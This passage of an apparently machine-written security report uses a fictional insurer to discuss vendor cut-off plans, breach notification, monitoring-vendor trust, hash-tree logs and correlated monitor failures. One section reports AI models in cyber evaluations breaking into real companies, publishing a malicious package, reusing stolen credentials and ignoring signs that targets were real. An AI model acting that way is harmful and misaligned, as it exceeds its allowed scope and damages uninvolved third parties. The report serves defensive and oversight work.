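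The limit has to apply to the vendor rather than to each credential. Otherwise an intruder who steals four tokens can read four times as much, and one who can request new tokens can read without limit. A limit also doesn't protect the records read before it is reached, and Cursor's attacker needed only the few traces that contained working credentials.

Losses from stolen model keys appear on a bill. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. At some organizations, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, says one cause of such losses is services that scale without limit by default. Some customers can't set a limit. METR, for example, had no way to cap spending on the kind of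 key the intruder misused, and it had no budget that could run out because it wasn't paying for the usage.

### Rehearsing the cut-off

Once Fernhill believes that someone else is using a vendor's credentials, speed depends on whether its staff already know what to switch off. For the monitoring vendor, the plan might be:

| Order | Action | Time allowed | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse every request from the vendor | 5 minutes | Comparisons with old traces; the vendor's power to pause agents |
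| 2 | Block the addresses that send updates and commands to its sensors | 10 minutes | Alerts and new detection rules on 20 servers |
| 3 | Stop the collector from forwarding traces | 15 minutes | The vendor's dashboards and failure reports |
| 4 | Cancel its roles, keys, refresh tokens and staff logins | 1 hour | Nothing more, if the first step worked |
| 5 | Replace every other credential within the vendor's reach | 1 day | Claims, for a few minutes per credential; any program that engineers forgot to update |
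| 6 | Look for keys, accounts and programs that the intruder added | 3 days | Whatever has to go offline for inspection |

The first action is to apply a single deny rule that overrides all the vendor's permissions. If Fernhill only stopped issuing tokens, existing ones could still work for up to an hour, and an unrestricted intruder could copy the archive in 33 minutes. Because the rule is also easy to remove after a false alarm, one on-call engineer should have the authority to apply it without waiting for a manager. Replacing many credentials at once is harder to reverse and needs two people.

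The credentials in the fifth row matter because canceling the vendor's key doesn't cancel other credentials the intruder found with it. Cursor's account of the attack describes deactivating the Fireworks key before describing the malicious extension, but doesn't date the deactivation. If events happened in that order, the attacker still had a working credential after Cursor deactivated the key. Cursor replaced exposed credentials in order of risk and later replaced every credential in use across its internal systems. It last saw the attacker on November 1, three days after the extension appeared.

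Fernhill can use its graph of vendor reach to write the list in advance. The payment key comes first, then the claims database key, then the email key. For each key, the list should name every program that uses it, because an engineer replacing a database key at 3 a.m. is unlikely to remember that a monthly report also needs it.

Cutting off a vendor disrupts the customer's service. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the morning after the first warning and disabled Insights. It also stopped using Fireworks to run open models in its product. Cursor moved its model traffic to other providers and switched off more of its own services than the evidence required, which interrupted some features. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks stopped letting customers upload and download datasets for some jobs. A company that has a second provider ready, with its own keys and a tested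 configuration, can disconnect a vendor without having to weigh the risk of an outage.

Notion also deleted all its data from Fireworks' systems two days after the first warning. Deletion protects against later theft, but it can destroy evidence if the vendor has no other copy. Before deleting its data, Fernhill should get a list of the files and ask the vendor to preserve its access logs and a sealed copy of the affected data, encrypted with a key that Fernhill holds.

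Twice a year, Fernhill rehearses the plan by applying the first four actions to a high-tier vendor for two hours on a quiet morning. An engineer saves a working token before the rehearsal and tries it after the first action. If the gateway still accepts the token, the rule has a gap. The team times each action and records every job that fails, noting any that the plan didn't mention. For the fifth action, the team can replace two or three real credentials at each rehearsal until it has covered them all.

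Two rehearsals a year for each of the three high-tier vendors, with four people spending half a day on each, would take 12 person-days a year. The first rehearsal will probably break something, so Fernhill should begin with test systems.

The same plan wouldn't work for the storage vendor, because Fernhill can't use its archive if it refuses all contact with the firm that holds it. Instead, Fernhill can withhold its encryption keys and switch to its second copy. It can rehearse this by running claims from the second copy for a morning.

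### When the vendor has to tell its customers

The cut-off can start only when somebody knows about the theft. Fireworks found the misuse on October 6, and the intruder read Uber's files on October 7. If Fireworks was Uber's provider, a warning on October 6 might have let Uber close the connection before the intruder read its files. Fireworks may not have known that early which customers were in danger, but a contract can require a vendor to warn every customer whose credentials or data the misused account could reach, without waiting for proof that the intruder reached them.

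Fernhill should ask for these terms:

1. The vendor phones Fernhill's on-call engineer within 24 hours of suspecting misuse. Email alone could sit unread over a weekend.
2. The first warning names the affected accounts and credentials, the dates, and the network addresses the intruder used. Braintrust's email to customers included technical signs of the intrusion and repair steps, as SecurityWeek reports.
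3. The vendor sends an update every two days until the investigation ends, even if it has found nothing new. Both Fireworks and Notion began with a narrower loss than the final one.
4. The vendor requires its own suppliers to warn it within 12 hours, since the October 24 intrusion began at one of them.
5. The vendor preserves the relevant logs for a year and gives Fernhill a copy of its affected data.
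6. Fernhill may disconnect at any time without breaking the contract, and doesn't pay for the service while it is disconnected.

Vendors have reasons to resist the 24-hour term. If a vendor with 10,000 customers reported every suspicion, it would send many false warnings, and customers might disconnect unnecessarily. Early warnings can also alert the intruder. Fernhill could accept a narrower trigger, such as confirmed use of an internal credential by an unknown person, as long as the vendor doesn't first have to prove that the person read Fernhill's data.

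The law sets firmer deadlines for companies to notify regulators and the public than for vendors to notify companies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives a company 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this to 96 hours. The regulation requires the vendor to tell the company "without undue delay" but sets no specific time limit. Regulators generally count the 72 hours from when the vendor informs the company, so a slow warning doesn't reduce the company's time to report, but it does give the intruder more time.

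Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell affected residents about a breach within 30 days, with extra time if they need it to determine the breach's scope. A vendor that holds data for someone else must tell the owner "immediately" after discovering the theft. Florida already had a 30-day deadline for reporting breaches to its attorney general in 2017, when the attorney general called Uber's delay over an earlier breach "inexcusable" (Insurance Journal, 2017).

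Whether a company meets a 30-day limit can depend on when the clock starts. Uber's provider warned it on October 9, and Uber determined on October 13 that the intruder had accessed personal information, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Uber's notice is dated November 10, 32 days after the provider's warning but 28 days after Uber's finding. Fernhill's contract should therefore define the event that starts each clock and require the vendor to record the hour it happened.

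## When the monitoring vendor itself has to be trusted

Fernhill can cut off a vendor only after somebody notices a problem. Its own staff can watch the scoring vendor through the gateway log, but for most of its agents and servers it relies on alerts from the monitoring vendor. An intruder who took over that vendor could read Fernhill's data and feed false information to the systems that decide who gets access.

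The difficulty follows from how zero trust works:

1. A zero-trust system grants or refuses each request on evidence.
2. Monitoring supplies much of that evidence, such as whether a machine is infected or an account is acting out of pattern.
3. Whoever controls the monitoring can therefore shape the decisions.

Suppose a program on one of the 20 servers that run the vendor's sensors requests a claimant's record. Fernhill's policy decision point checks the program's identity, its network address and a health score from the sensor. An intruder who has taken over the server passes the first two checks but fails the third once the sensor detects the malware. An intruder who also controls the vendor can send a clean score and pass all three. Someone who can change the scores but has no valid identity can't read the record, but can still mark all 20 servers as infected, and the decision point will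 then refuse every request from those servers.

Fernhill's policy determines how much the vendor can influence a decision. The vendor controls one of three checks here, but if it also hosted the decision point, it would control all of them. Some policies also relax other checks when a score is good, for instance by skipping the second login factor. Fernhill should never let a good score replace another check. Under that rule, false clean scores can remove the protection that monitoring added to these decisions, but they can't grant access that would have been denied without monitoring.

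### NIST's list of threats

SP 800-207 lists seven threats to a zero-trust system, four of which directly concern a monitoring vendor. The other three are network disruption, stolen credentials and traffic that the company can't inspect.

One threat is subversion of the decision process. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can configure the policy engine could change its rules without approval, or break something by mistake. They recommend monitoring the decision components and logging and auditing every configuration change. This works only if the monitoring can be trusted. If Fernhill's monitoring vendor also monitored those components and kept the log, an intruder at the vendor could hide the record of a changed rule. Fernhill should keep that log itself, where the vendor can't write to it.

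Stored monitoring data is another target for attackers. Network scans and traffic records can show them how a company's systems fit together, and the tool that holds the access policies can show which accounts are most worth stealing. Rose and colleagues recommend the strictest access rules for both the data and the tool, allowing access only from designated administrator accounts. When a vendor stores the data, those administrators work for the vendor. Fernhill's hourly export of settings and permissions doesn't let the vendor log in, but it does give the vendor this kind of information. Running the vendor's analysis software in Fernhill's own cloud account would keep that information within Fernhill.

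A company can also become dependent on one vendor's data formats. If the vendor then has a security problem, leaving may be extremely expensive or take a long time. Suppose Fernhill has written 400 detection rules in its vendor's language, and an engineer needs half an hour to translate and test each one. Moving them would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, during which Fernhill would have to choose between a vendor it distrusts and weaker monitoring. Fernhill's collector can store records in an open format such as OpenTelemetry, which many products can read. Fernhill should also keep a plain description of each rule, because rules are usually harder to move than records.

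The last of the four is the use of software in place of human administrators. In 2020, Rose and colleagues described how to authenticate such programs as an open issue. A program may need only a key to log in where a person would need a second factor. An attacker could steal that key, or trick the program into using its access on the attacker's behalf, which is known as a confused deputy attack. The program may also raise false alarms or miss attacks, and Rose and colleagues recommend retuning it regularly to correct this. AI models used for monitoring can also make mistakes or be misled, as Anthropic found with one of its own monitors.

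### Silence, false reports and misuse of powers

An intruder who controls a monitor can suppress its reports, send false ones or misuse its powers, and each of these failures needs a different remedy.

| Failure | Example at Fernhill | Remedies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | An agent pays false claims, and the vendor sends no alert | Record counts, regular signals, planted test failures | The intruder suppresses alerts about one agent only |
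| False reports | An infected server receives a clean health score | A second source of evidence | Both sources depend on the same sensor |
| Misuse of powers | A sensor update copies claimants' files, much as the SolarWinds updates let attackers in | Fewer powers, staged updates, two approvers | The harmful code stays dormant until every server has it |

Fernhill has to decide what happens when a health score doesn't arrive. If the decision point grants requests anyway, an intruder can get past the check by stopping the sensor. If it refuses them, an outage at the vendor stops 20 servers. Fernhill could accept the last good score for 15 minutes, then refuse payments and medical letters while allowing less sensitive work to continue.

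Engineers call a system "fail-open" if it lets people in when a check breaks. The misuse of a model key at METR in March 2026 began with such a flaw. A researcher's application silently disabled its own login check, which left a server open to the internet for several days. The server held the key, and an intruder used it over three weeks to consume about $600,000 worth of credits.

An engineer who investigates a false alarm will usually find nothing wrong, but a false all-clear looks the same as a day without failures. Fernhill can test for both silence and false all-clears by planting fake failures in its agents' work and checking whether the vendor reports them. This works well against a monitor that has stopped altogether but less well against one that omits only some alerts. Suppose an intruder suppresses alerts about one of Fernhill's 200 agents. If Fernhill plants one failure a day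 on an agent chosen at random, it has only a 14% chance of testing that agent within 30 days. With ten a day, the chance rises to 78%. The fakes also have to resemble real failures, or the intruder can recognize them and let those alerts through.

Official guidance has begun to call for testing monitors. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, including validating and securing the monitors. Such tests found gaps at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), where some emulated tests of its detection systems produced no notable events. An audit by the agency's inspector general, *The FDIC's Incident Detection and Response Program*, recommends using those results to identify what the detection rules miss.

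### Tamper-evident logs

An intruder at the monitoring vendor might also rewrite old records to hide a theft. A tamper-evident log lets Fernhill detect any later change to an entry. Most such logs rely on a hash tree, built from the hashes (fingerprints) of the entries. For a log with eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
entries    1      2      3      4      5      6      7      8
hashes     h1     h2     h3     h4     h5     h6     h7     h8
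pairs      h12           h34           h56           h78
fours      h1234                       h5678
root       h12345678
```

Each hash below the first row of hashes is the hash of the two above it, so the root depends on every entry. Fernhill saves the root. Later, the vendor can prove that entry 3 is still in the log, unchanged, by supplying the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Fernhill checks the proof in four steps:

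1. It hashes the entry to get h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It hashes h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the saved root.

If anyone has changed the entry, the result won't match. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, are enough to prove that an entry is in a log of a million. A log of all 10 million traces in Fernhill's archive would need 24 hashes.

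The method works only if someone other than the vendor keeps a copy of the root. A vendor that held the only copy could change an entry, recalculate every hash that depends on it and present a new root. If Fernhill collects a root every hour, an intruder can alter without detection only the entries that arrived since the last root, or about 4,200 traces. Fernhill's collector can close that gap by hashing each trace before sending it.

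A hash tree also allows deletion. After seven days, the vendor can delete a trace but keep its hash, so the rest of the log can still be verified. A short entry such as a policy number would be easy to guess from its hash, so the collector should add a random value to each entry before hashing it and delete that value along with the entry.

A tamper-evident log shows whether records were altered later, but not whether events went unrecorded. When one of OpenAI's services stopped publishing audit entries in November 2025, a hash tree built over the remaining entries would have passed every check. The log also doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If an infected server reports that it is healthy, the tree preserves that false record. Numbering the records won't expose missing events if an intruder controls the program that assigns the numbers, because that program can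 omit an event without leaving a gap in the sequence.

### Two monitors with a common blind spot

Fernhill could hire a second monitoring vendor to catch what the first one misses. If each vendor misses 10% of intrusions and their misses are independent, 1% of intrusions (0.1 × 0.1) get past both.

Two monitors often have blind spots in common. Both may read the same log, run on the same cloud or buy detection rules from the same supplier. Let m be the share of intrusions that each monitor misses, and c the share of those misses that come from a common cause, which blinds both monitors at once. The share of intrusions that both miss is approximately

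c × m + ((1 − c) × m)²

If a fifth of each monitor's misses have a common cause, both monitors miss 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%, of intrusions. The second monitor still catches nearly three-quarters of the intrusions the first one misses, but more than twice as many get past both as you would expect from multiplying their miss rates.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by two monitors | Missed by three monitors |
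|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| One-fifth | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| One-half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

A common cause produces a fifth of the misses, so adding monitors cannot bring the miss rate below 2%. Fernhill would gain more by removing that cause than by hiring a third vendor.

Finding out how much two monitors' misses overlap takes a large test. In 500 rehearsed attacks, Fernhill would expect both monitors to miss about 13 if a fifth of their misses had a common cause, and 5 if their misses were independent. In 40 attacks, the expected numbers are about 1 and 0.4, too close to tell apart.

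A second vendor also adds risk. If an intruder has a 0.5% chance of taking over each vendor in a year, the chance of a takeover of at least one is about 1%. Fernhill can also run its own independent check every night, comparing the payments its bank made with the claims its staff approved. This comparison uses no traces or sensors and gives no outsider any access. It would catch a false payment that both monitors had missed, but too late to stop it, and it can't detect stolen data.

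A simple check like this also answers the objection that every monitor needs another monitor to watch it. A program that compares two lists may be a hundred lines long, so Fernhill's engineers can read all of it, which they can't do with a vendor's sensor. Fernhill still has to trust its own engineers and its bank's records.

### One testing vendor and four AI companies

Companies that use the same supplier can share a blind spot. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) linked incidents at three AI companies to Irregular, an Israeli startup that tests models' hacking abilities before release. Evaluation firms like Irregular are monitoring vendors in the broad sense, since customers use their results as evidence of how a model behaves.

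The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. The models had internet access, although their instructions said they did not, and some of them attacked real companies.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. After OpenAI disclosed the separate attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs:

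- In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- In another run, the model published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to go further.
- In the last, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

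Anthropic told Irregular about the error on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that the same kind of error had let an OpenAI model break into a real website, according to OpenAI (2026). Meta confirmed its own case on August 5. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, 2026).

The August accounts were incomplete. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during Irregular's tests (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository.

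Irregular published its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It agrees with its customers that the internet connection was a mistake and that a fictional name matched a real one, but the accounts differ on other points.

| Question | Irregular | Its customers |
|---|---|---|
| How many test scenarios were involved? | The issue came from a single scenario | Anthropic: each of its three incidents involved a different scenario |
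| Who found the problem? | Irregular acted after "working with one of our customers" | Anthropic: its own review found it, and it then told Irregular |
| Whose mistake was it? | Irregular's, in the choice of name; it also wants clearer agreement with customers about each test | Meta: Irregular's; Anthropic: a misunderstanding between the two companies |
| How far did the models go? | They exploited a poorly protected site | Anthropic: basic techniques, but "extensive lengths" to publish the package |

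The first disagreement matters most. A single scenario explains OpenAI's incident and the first of Anthropic's, where the names matched, but not the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The open internet connection could be the "same underlying issue" that Irregular says lay behind all the disclosures, but then the fault would lie in how Irregular set up several tests rather than in one unlucky name.

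Sabin cites an unnamed source who said Irregular and the AI companies hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, which fits Anthropic's account of who was responsible better than Meta's. Anthropic also concedes that either company could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking the internet connections beforehand and reading the logs during the tests.

Irregular offers a reasonable explanation for missing the attacks. Its logs are full of attacks by design, so a hacking detector flags nearly everything. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figure of 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is consistent with that. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of those runs would have produced about 1,400 false alerts. But in a test meant to run without internet access,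 any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model uses it for, so an alarm for such connections wouldn't have to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

That alarm wouldn't work for tests that need the internet, which Irregular considers necessary for some realistic scenarios. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began such a test on July 25, and models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the test's limits. AISI's security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. Similar faults at Irregular went unnoticed for months. AISI still thought its own controls were too weak. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and added real-time monitoring and tighter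 internet controls before resuming most of its work.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, treats the episode as a failure of supplier management, because one faulty test environment explains what had looked like separate breakouts at separate companies. Constantin is right about the open connection but leaves out how the models behaved once they were online, which Anthropic later judged more severely than it had in July.

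How the news came out also matters to customers. On August 7, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had notified all the relevant AI companies in late July, so it presumably knew about Google when the reporter asked. It may have owed Google confidentiality, and it says it timed its own report to follow its customers' statements. Google felt the incidents didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

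A customer of a shared vendor therefore can't count on hearing about another customer's incident. Fernhill's contracts should require vendors to report any fault in a system Fernhill uses, even if the fault has so far harmed only another customer. A vendor can do this without naming that customer.

### In-house or outside monitoring

Fernhill could avoid depending on a vendor by doing the monitoring itself. Fewer outsiders would hold its data, and its staff would know which unusual activity was planned. But a company that checks itself may overlook its own mistakes or be slow to report them.

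Anthropic's review supports in-house monitoring, because its own staff found incidents that the vendor had missed. The company responded by expanding its monitoring of test transcripts and checking its vendors more rigorously. The review doesn't support relying on in-house monitoring alone, because Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, which it had asked to investigate, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

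Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and an AI model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic also withdrew part of its earlier explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure to train the models to behave well, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. A company has an interest in the milder explanation, though Anthropic published the correction itself.

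Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues for outsiders with much deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for evaluators who work inside an AI company with the same access as employees. It gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is insufficient:

1. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release.
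2. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.
3. A model may recognize that it is in a test and behave differently.

Leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo also stands to gain from the arrangement, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator and sells a monitoring product. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that voluntary guidance from US agencies also favors outside checks.

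The more access an evaluator has, the more attractive it is to attackers. METR handles keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, and confidential information about training and release dates. In May 2026, attackers who may have wanted access to such models probed its public systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible. The viewer's database was meant to hold only results from less sensitive models, but someone had accidentally added some sensitive results. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had used it.

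An outside firm isn't fully independent either. Customers choose and usually pay their monitoring vendors, and a vendor that embarrasses a customer may lose the contract. Even a nonprofit can depend on the companies it examines. A model developer had given METR the credits that were stolen, and METR showed its account of the two incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

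For Fernhill, a mixture is probably best. Its own staff would keep the raw logs and do the daily monitoring. Twice a year, an outside team would spend two weeks in Fernhill's offices with access to everything, including the monitoring system itself, and leave with only its findings. It would report to Fernhill's board, so that the people who run the monitoring couldn't soften the results. The outsiders would have access for 28 days a year instead of 365. Between visits, though, a mistake by Fernhill's own staff could go unnoticed for more than five months. A small company may also be unable to staff its monitoring around the clock. In that case, using a vendor with limited powers is safer than leaving the systems unmonitored at night.

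### How much risk zero-trust programs remove

Good measurements of zero trust's overall effect are scarce. A company can't count the intrusions it prevented by refusing requests, and companies that adopt zero trust differ from others in size, budget and the attackers they attract. They also mean different things by the term.

The best-known figures on zero-trust adoption come from the research company Gartner, which surveyed security leaders in late 2023 and published the results in April 2024. It reported that 63% of organizations had fully or partly adopted a zero-trust strategy. For most of them, the strategy covered half or less of their systems and reduced overall risk by a quarter or less. These were the leaders' own estimates, and they predate the widespread use of AI agents and the vendor breaches of 2025 and 2026.

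Official audits mostly don't measure how much zero trust reduces intrusions or losses. GAO found that the plans of 17 of 22 federal agencies did not fully address the guidance, but this doesn't show how many intrusions better plans would have stopped. The FDIC audit tested only detection, which is one part of zero trust. NIST demonstrated with its 19 example systems that commercial products can work together in common situations, but not how much those products reduce losses. SP 800-207 claims only that a well-run zero-trust system can reduce overall risk.

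A company can measure part of the effect on its own systems. Fernhill could rehearse 40 intrusions that each start with a credential stolen from a vendor, once under its old rules and once under the new ones. Suppose 30 reach customer data or the payment system under the old rules and 6 do under the new ones, a reduction of 80%. If intrusions through vendors account for 30% of Fernhill's expected losses, and those losses also fall by 80%, the new rules reduce its total expected losses by 24%.

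That estimate is near the upper end of what most of Gartner's respondents reported, even though the new rules perform well in the rehearsals. Most of the remaining loss comes from routes the rules don't cover, such as an employee approving a false claim. The estimate is probably too high, because the rehearsals include only attacks that Fernhill thought of, and real attackers would look for others.
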